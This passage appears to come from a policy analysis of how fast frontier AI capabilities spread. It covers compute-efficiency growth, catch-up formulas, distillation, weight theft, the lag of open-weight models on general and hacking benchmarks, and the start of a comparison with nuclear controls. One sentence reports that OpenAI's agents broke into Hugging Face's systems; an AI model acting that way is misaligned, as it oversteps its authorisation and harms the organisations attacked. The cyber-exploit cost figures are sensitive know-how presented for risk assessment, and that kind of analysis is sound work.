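Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance each year. At g = 3.92, performance that costs $1 billion now will cost $255 million in a year. By then, $1 billion will buy 3.92 times as much effective compute, enough for tasks nearly twice as long if e is 0.454.

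In their model, performance p depends on the investment i through two functions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. Pilz and colleagues don't specify the functions' shapes, so the model predicts the order in which actors reach a capability but not the dates. The large investor reaches it first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually by individuals.

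This result assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits from each improvement, and that nobody can use a model they didn't train. The large investor's lead then shrinks only if performance approaches a ceiling, or if returns diminish so quickly that the effect is much the same. The ceiling can be practical as well as technical. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and a voice assistant that recognises a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. Large investors can stay dominant even if their lead in performance shrinks, for instance by building their models into products that customers find hard to leave.

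Relaxing the assumptions mostly favors the large investor, because its budget grows faster than other people's and it can keep its discoveries secret. But smaller spenders benefit if the finished model is released or leaks.

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the most expensive general-purpose models, but note an exception for specialised biology. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train. At $2.25 per chip-hour, that computing costs about $250. If a narrow model of that size were dangerous, nearly everyone could afford to train it from the start, and the formula would give no protective delay.

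### How fast efficiency grows

The hardware part of g is fairly well known. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of performance per dollar about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI's figure since 2023 is 1.49. But progress is uneven, and Epoch AI found almost no gain until mid-2024, so a date calculated from the formula could easily be off by a year.

The algorithmic part is much less certain. The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). This means that efficiency improved by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI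 Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) used a rate like this to forecast that the cost of training a model to any given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. The five years end in March 2029, but some individual cases allow a rough check:

| Result | First cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
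| Image classifier with 93% accuracy | Over $1,000 in 2017 | $5 in 2021 | 3.8-fold |
| Performance of GPT-3 | At least $4.6 million in 2020 | A tenth, two years later | 3.2-fold |
| Performance of GPT-4 | Cost in early 2023 | About a tenth in late 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) | 3.7-fold |

The first two cases come from Pilz and colleagues, and the third is the IAPS comparison. All three are close to the forecast rate, although only the third came after the forecast, and people tend to publicise cheap replications more than expensive ones.

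CNAS also considered actors who can't buy better chips, for example because of export controls, and expected them to train the equivalent of a frontier model two to three years after the original. The formula gives a similar delay of 2.2 to 2.5 years for a tenfold shortfall, if algorithms double in efficiency every eight to nine months and hardware doesn't improve.

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The paper estimates how capability rises with compute and attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. Its main estimate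 of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on which family of models is used to relate capability to compute.

Others measure the fall directly by choosing a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fitting a line through them. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The 60-fold estimate is a weighted average across capability levels, based on lines fitted to models released between 2023 and 2025, but the median across the same levels is 16-fold.

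Anson Ho, a co-author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and was sceptical of trend lines based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would give an implausible 244-million-fold gain (5^12). One capability level in the direct estimates shows a 30,000-fold yearly gain. Critics also object that inefficient models, including Grok 3, inflate the starting compute figures. The estimate is still a 44-fold gain without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, so inefficient models don't fully explain the large gains.

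The estimates also measure different things. The 2024 study covers pre-training, while the later ones include some gains from post-training, better data and learning from stronger models. Developers may also train for the benchmarks, in which case scores improve faster than the abilities they are meant to measure. The 2024 estimate also relies on the assumption that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

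Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He compares OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used a similar amount of training compute and did much worse on MMLU. That comparison implies an improvement of twofold to fivefold a year. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could have produced tenfold growth. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, yet the two designs aren't very different. He attributes much of the gain to better data, including text from other models.

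This suggests using the historical rate of about 3 for someone who trains from scratch, with no stronger model to learn from. Someone who can use a stronger model's outputs may get closer to 10. With hardware included, g is roughly 4 to 15, and the $10 million spender waits 1.7 to 3.4 years. The 60-fold figure would shorten the wait to about a year, but the evidence for it is too weak to use for planning, except as a worst case.

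Algorithmic progress weakens a legal limit stated in operations, but cheaper chips don't, because they don't change how many operations a training run takes. A billion dollars buys about 4 × 10^26 operations. If algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed 2.8-fold a year, a capability that first takes that many would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 3.6 years. At tenfold a year, it would do so after 1.6 years. Barnett concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering such thresholds, and that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

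### Improvements that only help large runs

The formula assumes that a new method helps every budget equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models and removing modern improvements one at a time. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the tested improvements made a model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard kind of network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

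They then compared LSTMs with transformers, the design behind today's language models, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale: it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to an early form of transformer. Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size against data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total is about 3,400-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

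At 10^16 operations, better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain over a decade, less than the gain from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones. A 20-fold gain over ten years is a factor of about 1.35 a year. Combined with the gain from hardware, that makes g about 2, the value in the slow row of the first table.

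That row is probably too slow for the spenders in the billion-dollar example. One H800 performs 10^16 operations in about 40 seconds. Even $1 million buys about 4 × 10^23 operations, more than the largest scale in that calculation, so all three smaller spenders already get the full benefit of the transformer. They could still be at a disadvantage if newer methods work only in even larger runs. The experiments can't show whether this is the case, because the models had at most 29 million parameters and the results for 2023 budgets are extrapolations across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out most improvements in data and everything after 2023.

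*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by reviewing published methods and running tests on a 165-million-parameter model. Three methods that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, whereas improvements that depend on scale can give gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. Multi-query attention, a scale-dependent method that saves memory, attracted little interest in 2019 because models were then too small to need it.

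But "large" may not mean very large. The final run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $6.3 million at $2.25 an hour, while Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million chip-hours. According to Josephson, DeepSeek's most effective innovations were ones that work best at scale, so a $10 million budget was enough to benefit from them.

A minimum run size would mainly delay the smallest spenders. If future methods helped only runs at least as large as those $20 million buys today, the $100 million spender would be unaffected. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, the $10 million spender would pass the minimum after 2.1 years, before it would have caught up without one. The $1 million spender would need 8.9 years to pass the minimum, whereas without one it would catch up after 5.1.

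Developers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the historical pattern exaggerates how far small spenders will fall behind.

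### Running the capability, and consumer hardware

Epoch AI found that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year on six benchmarks, including 40-fold a year for GPT-4's level on advanced science questions. These are prices per token, and newer models often use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark, which fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

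Part of that fall comes from competition between sellers. To exclude this effect, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can offer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that they attributed about a 1.3-fold fall a year to hardware and about a 3-fold fall to algorithms. Together these give about 3.9-fold a year, close to the 3.92 assumed for training, so running and training models seem to become more efficient at similar rates.

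People who don't train models can still get a new capability quickly by using consumer hardware. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones available 6 to 12 months earlier. These are smaller models that somebody else has trained to the same score, since the former frontier models don't fit on the card. The lag on real work may be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

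Someone who had to train that model for $2,500 would wait 9.4 years by the catch-up formula, since the budget is 400,000 times smaller than $1 billion and g = 3.92. The wait is 6 to 12 months for someone who only has to run a released model, because they don't pay for its training. The formula is therefore a poor guide to when ordinary people will have a capability, unless nobody releases a model that has it.

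### Secret methods and experiments

A frontier developer that keeps its methods to itself can delay smaller spenders in two ways. If it reached the capability with methods that others lack, they have to make up that advantage as well as the difference in budget. Let s be the factor by which the secret methods raise efficiency. The formula becomes

t = ln(r × s) / ln(g)

With s = 3, about a year of algorithmic progress, the $10 million spender waits 4.2 years instead of 3.4. With s = 60, which Mertens and colleagues found to be Microsoft's lead over small developers, it waits 6.4 years.

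Secrecy can also lower g. If the smaller spender neither learned of new methods nor discovered any, only hardware would improve. At a factor of 1.49 a year, the $10 million spender would wait 11.5 years. That is an extreme case, because methods spread when employees change companies, when details leak and when several groups have the same idea. However, Pilz and colleagues observed that developers were publishing less. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some frontier developers also design their own chips, which gives them a cost advantage that others can't easily copy.

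The formula gives too early a date because it compares only the costs of final training runs, while a smaller spender's total budget also has to cover experiments and failed attempts. If a tenth of a $10 million budget goes into the final run, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, that run costs $1 million and the wait is 5.1 years. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, the wait is 4.5 years. CNAS estimated in 2024 that the final run for a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, and that earlier runs and experiments brought the total to around $100 million. The more of those experiments a smaller spender can skip, the less of that extra cost it has to pay.

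### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A developer with the best model can use it to find better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, and there are now early signs of it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% a year later. This measures coding output, and research may not speed up as much.

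This brings a smaller spender's date forward if the discoveries become public, but can push it back if they stay secret. Suppose automated research improved efficiency 100,000-fold in one year, which Ho gives about a 15% chance of happening once AI can do the research. If every discovery became public as it was made, the $1 million spender would match the billion-dollar model in about seven months. If the discoveries stayed secret and the developer used them to reach a new dangerous capability with a $1 billion run, s would be 100,000. The $10 million spender would then wait 11.8 years for that capability, assuming g stayed at 3.92 for everyone else.

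Ho thinks a shortage of compute will probably prevent such extreme growth, because testing new methods takes large experiments and some of the gains appear only in large runs. Better data could be an exception. Josephson adds that the leading laboratories can test ideas on dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, which may be enough to find methods that smaller groups would dismiss as useless. Even without automated research, this gives the largest spenders an advantage in finding improvements. Smaller spenders benefit only after they learn of those improvements or get a model that already contains them.

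## Checking whether the capability can be copied instead of paid for

The waits in the billion-dollar example, such as 3.4 years for the $10 million spender, apply to someone who trains a model without help from a better one. Once a capability exists, others may be able to copy it by one of four routes.

| Route | What the copier gets | What the copier still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | A finished model that its developer chose to release | Running it |
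| Stealing weights | A finished model, perhaps one that nobody has released | The theft, and running it |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers, to use as training data | The answers, and a cheaper training run |
| Imitation | Methods, from papers, leaks or new staff | A full training run, and some experiments |

### Taking a finished model

A model's weights are a large file. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes more equipment, because the chips have to hold all the parameters in memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 chips could hold the parameters and 40 would leave some working space. At $2.25 per chip-hour, 40 chips cost $90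 an hour. The $1 million spender could run a copy continuously for 15 months.

A thief who takes a closed model gets the same benefits as someone who downloads an open one. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model, block a user or withdraw it. A closed model can also be stolen before its release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. A thief who took the file the day training ended would have had the model seven months before any customer.

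The risk of theft can't be estimated from trends in compute and efficiency, because it depends on how well developers guard a model's weights and how hard others try to get them. But even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose five developers have a dangerous model and each has a 5% chance per year (an invented figure) of having its weights stolen. Over the 3.4 years that the $10 million spender would otherwise wait, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95^17, or 58%. The consequences depend on the thief. A government would probably keep the weights to itself, so only one more actor would have the model. Other leaks make the weights available to everyone. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

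### Whether copying makes up for a tenfold compute gap

A company that copies a model through distillation or imitation still has to train its own. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether these methods save enough for companies with a tenth of the compute to keep up with the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

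Ho thinks frontier developers are more likely than smaller companies to discover the next better method. They have more compute for experiments, and they pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Still, a shortage of compute pushes smaller companies to economise and take risks, and DeepSeek has come up with influential techniques.

Imitation has worked better. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies built their own reasoning models within months. But Ho doubts that imitation can make up for a tenfold gap. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the frontier developers kept advancing. MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending on experiments also suggests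 that they still have to search for methods themselves, despite copying. Frontier developers can copy too, and if both sides save by the same proportion, the gap remains tenfold.

That last objection applies to companies in a race. Someone who wants a threshold capability benefits from any method that spreads, whether or not the frontier developer also does. But the catch-up formula already includes these methods in efficiency growth, so subtracting a further saving for imitation would count the same saving twice.

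### What distillation saves

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to predict them token by token. The answers contain worked reasoning that the weaker model would otherwise have had to discover by trial and error. (Strictly, the term refers to copying the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token, but commercial services usually supply only the text.)

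DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Ho reports the results on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
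| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability in science. It scores 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would earn 25%. To reach a given score, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH.

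A single benchmark is therefore a poor guide, and there is little evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Ho treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because the training included other improvements. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In one comparison, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, although the small models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

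Ho tentatively concludes from this that distillation can make training several times cheaper while keeping a broad range of abilities. He doubts that it makes training ten times cheaper, and would be surprised if a model a hundredth the size of its teacher kept the same range. Overall, he thinks a company with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough as big as reasoning models could change that.

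*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an Interconnects essay by the researcher Nathan Lambert, likewise calls distillation "not a panacea". A company that wants a model to reason in many settings also has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

The data for distillation is affordable. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. If a stronger model's output cost $25 per million tokens, that many tokens would cost $100,000, a tenth of the $1 million spender's budget. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, which would cost $2.5 million at the same price.

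### Correcting the waits

If distillation divides the compute that a smaller spender needs by d, the wait becomes

t = ln(r / d) / ln(g)

where r is again the ratio of the budgets and g is efficiency growth. For the $10 million spender, r is 100. With g = 3.92 and a fivefold saving, the wait is ln(20) / ln(3.92), or about 2.2 years instead of 3.4.

| Smaller spender | No distillation | Fivefold saving | Tenfold saving |
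|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.7 years | 0.5 years | None |
| $10 million | 3.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| $1 million | 5.1 years | 3.9 years | 3.4 years |

A fivefold saving takes about 1.2 years off every wait. It matters most to the $100 million spender, whose wait falls to half a year. These figures shouldn't be combined with the fast rate of g = 15, because the estimates behind that rate already include some learning from stronger models.

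Two real cases allow a rough check of the formula. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. At g = 3.92, a model trained with a tenth of the compute should be 1.7 years behind, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 only 130 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index 173 days later, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. To fit either case, the formula needs an extra reduction in compute of about sixfold.

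The sixfold figure is close to Ho's "several-fold", but it isn't a measurement of distillation, because it includes both imitation and better data and may include training aimed at the benchmarks. Both compute estimates for OpenAI's models are also speculative.

Dangerous capabilities may also be harder to copy, because training on a model's outputs can transfer only what that model will output. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 never reached the test's most serious outcome in 41 tasks, while the most capable comparison models reached it in 20 on average. On general benchmarks, however, Kimi K3 was only three months behind.

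US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* plausibly explains Kimi K3's weak score: Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so Fable's answers would have contained few examples to learn from.

If closed models refuse to demonstrate a skill, a developer can train it directly. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model then beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws. A fivefold saving is therefore a reasonable assumption for general ability, but may be too generous for a skill that closed models won't demonstrate.

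### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by finding when closed models first reached the same score. Estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months.

**General ability.** In October 2025, Epoch AI compared when the best closed and open-weight models had reached each level of its index since 2023. On average, open-weight models got there 3.5 months later, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.3 months (the 90% confidence interval). In May 2026, it measured, for each day since January, how much earlier closed models had reached the level of that day's best open-weight model. The average was four months.

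Both studies allow for noise by counting a near-tie as catching up. In the 2026 study, an open-weight model had to beat the older closed model in only 5% of resampled datasets. Requiring its actual score to be higher would lengthen the lag by two months, to six.

**Public and private tests.** In spring 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on eight benchmarks whose questions are mostly secret, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open-weight model passing it. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers train for public tests, either on purpose or by leaving the questions in their training data.

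The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the models' scores, and some developers of closed models had access to parts of the "private" tests. The lag in ordinary work could still be longer than either figure, because real work resembles a benchmark even less.

**Task length.** Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates from METR's time horizons that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. At that lag, closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that task length has an elasticity of 0.454 to training compute, which implies that 3.4 times the compute would give the same lead. The difference in budgets is much bigger, so copying seems to have narrowed the gap without closing it.

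**Hacking.** In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it tested the models on fewer networks than tasks.

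The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, 10,000 such tasks would cost $125,000 with Opus 4.5 and $2,800 with V4-Pro. When a task is easy enough for a cheap open-weight model, running costs therefore give less protection against attacks on thousands of targets.

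The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months, measured by the length of hacking task a model can complete. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index restricted to security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this version, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

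The newest figures come from Raschka, who uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. On 3 December it was 93 days behind, scoring 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Measurement | Date | Lag |
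|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| METR task length, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking tasks and simulated attacks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
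| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, at release | 4 November 2026 | 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, a month later | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

The last two rows describe the same model. An open-weight model's lag grows by a day each day until a better one replaces it, so a lag measured at release is always shorter than one measured later. This also explains part of the difference between AISI's estimate and Epoch's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out about seven and six months before Epoch published its cyber figures, but only about six and four months before the end of August, when Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.3's weights. The two organisations may therefore disagree very little.

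It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up with each new generation of closed models in half the time they took for the previous one, but this pattern is based on only three generations. Open models needed about 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and five to six months to match the first reliable agents.

*Prediction* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would close on 3 December. Dborin didn't believe this, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had held steady at just under five months. On 3 December the gap was 93 days. For planning, an official could reasonably assume a gap of 4 to 7 months for hacking, and up to 10 months for abilities that public tests measure badly.

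### What the lags leave out

The companies that release leading open-weight models are large, so a four-month lag doesn't show how long a small group would need to build the same thing. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $15 million. If Moonshot divided its compute between final runs and experiments much as OpenAI and MiniMax did, its research compute cost between $65 million and $150 million. That would make Moonshot roughly the $100 million spender in the example, who waits half a year with distillation. The lags can't be used to estimate what someone with $10 million or $1 million could train.

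Someone with $1 million to spend doesn't need to train a model if a company like Moonshot releases its own. They then wait 4 to 7 months, like everyone else, instead of 3.9 years. The shorter lag depends so much on a few companies' decisions that it could change suddenly even if nobody's technical ability changes.

Developers sometimes change their minds about releasing models openly. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed at first. Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek released R1. Lambert expects Chinese developers to run short of funds before their American rivals do, and expects the shortage to affect their models three to nine months later. He also doubts that a national ban on open models would work, because another country could train a near-frontier model and release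 it.

The lags also describe only past progress. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict how soon open models would repeat those jumps. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found in late September, only five months after Mythos Preview, that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits without human help. On Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scores 160, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165.

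Finally, an equal score doesn't guarantee equal usefulness. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they chose. When Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even when the instructions were clear. An attacker using an open-weight model for a long, unfamiliar task might have the same trouble.

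### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the choice of what to release

A developer can choose what an open-weight model is good at, as well as whether to release it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

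The cut was small compared with the model's overall progress. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test, and K3.1 Pro still gained 48 points over it, instead of the 57.5 it would otherwise have gained. The two models share the same base and differ mainly in that K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Some of that general training evidently helps with hacking too. Filtering the data may work better for skills that depend on specialist knowledge than for skills that come from ordinary programming.

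Anyone who downloads the weights can also undo the choice by training the model further, and the published scores don't show how much it would cost to restore what Moonshot left out. Still, Moonshot released the best open-weight model in the world despite giving up some hacking ability. If other developers did the same, the lag for a dangerous skill could grow while the general lag stayed at a few months.

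Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, then held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. The delay added little to a lag of several months, but it gave those partners a short head start in looking for flaws.

### Whether open release helps defenders

Releasing weights has benefits as well as risks. AISI warns that a release can't be reversed, but also points out that organisations can run an open model privately, adapt it to their needs and rely on it not to change. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Lambert adds that governments and companies may not want one or two firms to control access to the most powerful systems.

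Defenders have also used open models against real attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

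The evidence on speed favours Papadatos. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. Having the same model helps a defender little if the slow part of the job is getting the fix to users.

A lag helps defenders only if they use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. If all models were closed, defenders would depend on developers for access, and a small hospital or a foreign government might not get it. An open release gives everyone access, including attackers, on the same day. For hacking, it is probably best to keep a model closed long enough for defenders to fix the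 most important flaws, then widen access.

That reasoning doesn't apply to biology. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks as well. A software company can send out a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, releasing its weights would help attackers much more than defenders, and a few months' delay would not be enough time to prepare.

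## Comparing AI compute with nuclear technology

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a government that wants to keep a capability scarce has to act while the model is being trained. People who favour controls on training often point to nuclear technology, which states have restricted and inspected for decades. Whether nuclear history supports their case depends on how well those controls worked, and why.

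### What makes nuclear technology controllable

A nuclear weapon contains fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The usual materials are plutonium and uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, so a bomb-maker has to raise that share, a process called enrichment. Plutonium forms in reactors, and a bomb-maker has to separate it chemically from the used fuel. Someone who knows how a bomb works still has to obtain this material. It can't be copied, so the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of bombs.

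Early enrichment plants were also easy to notice. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes the nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp on the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which covered 44 acres under one roof, employed some 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Uranium itself is radioactive, so border guards can detect it and inspectors can identify it.

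States can also keep civil nuclear power apart from weapons. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, while the reactor at Bushehr in Iran runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes American agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this difference. The partner country receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself, so it gets electricity without the equipment that could make bomb material.

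### How inspectors account for the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 it applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

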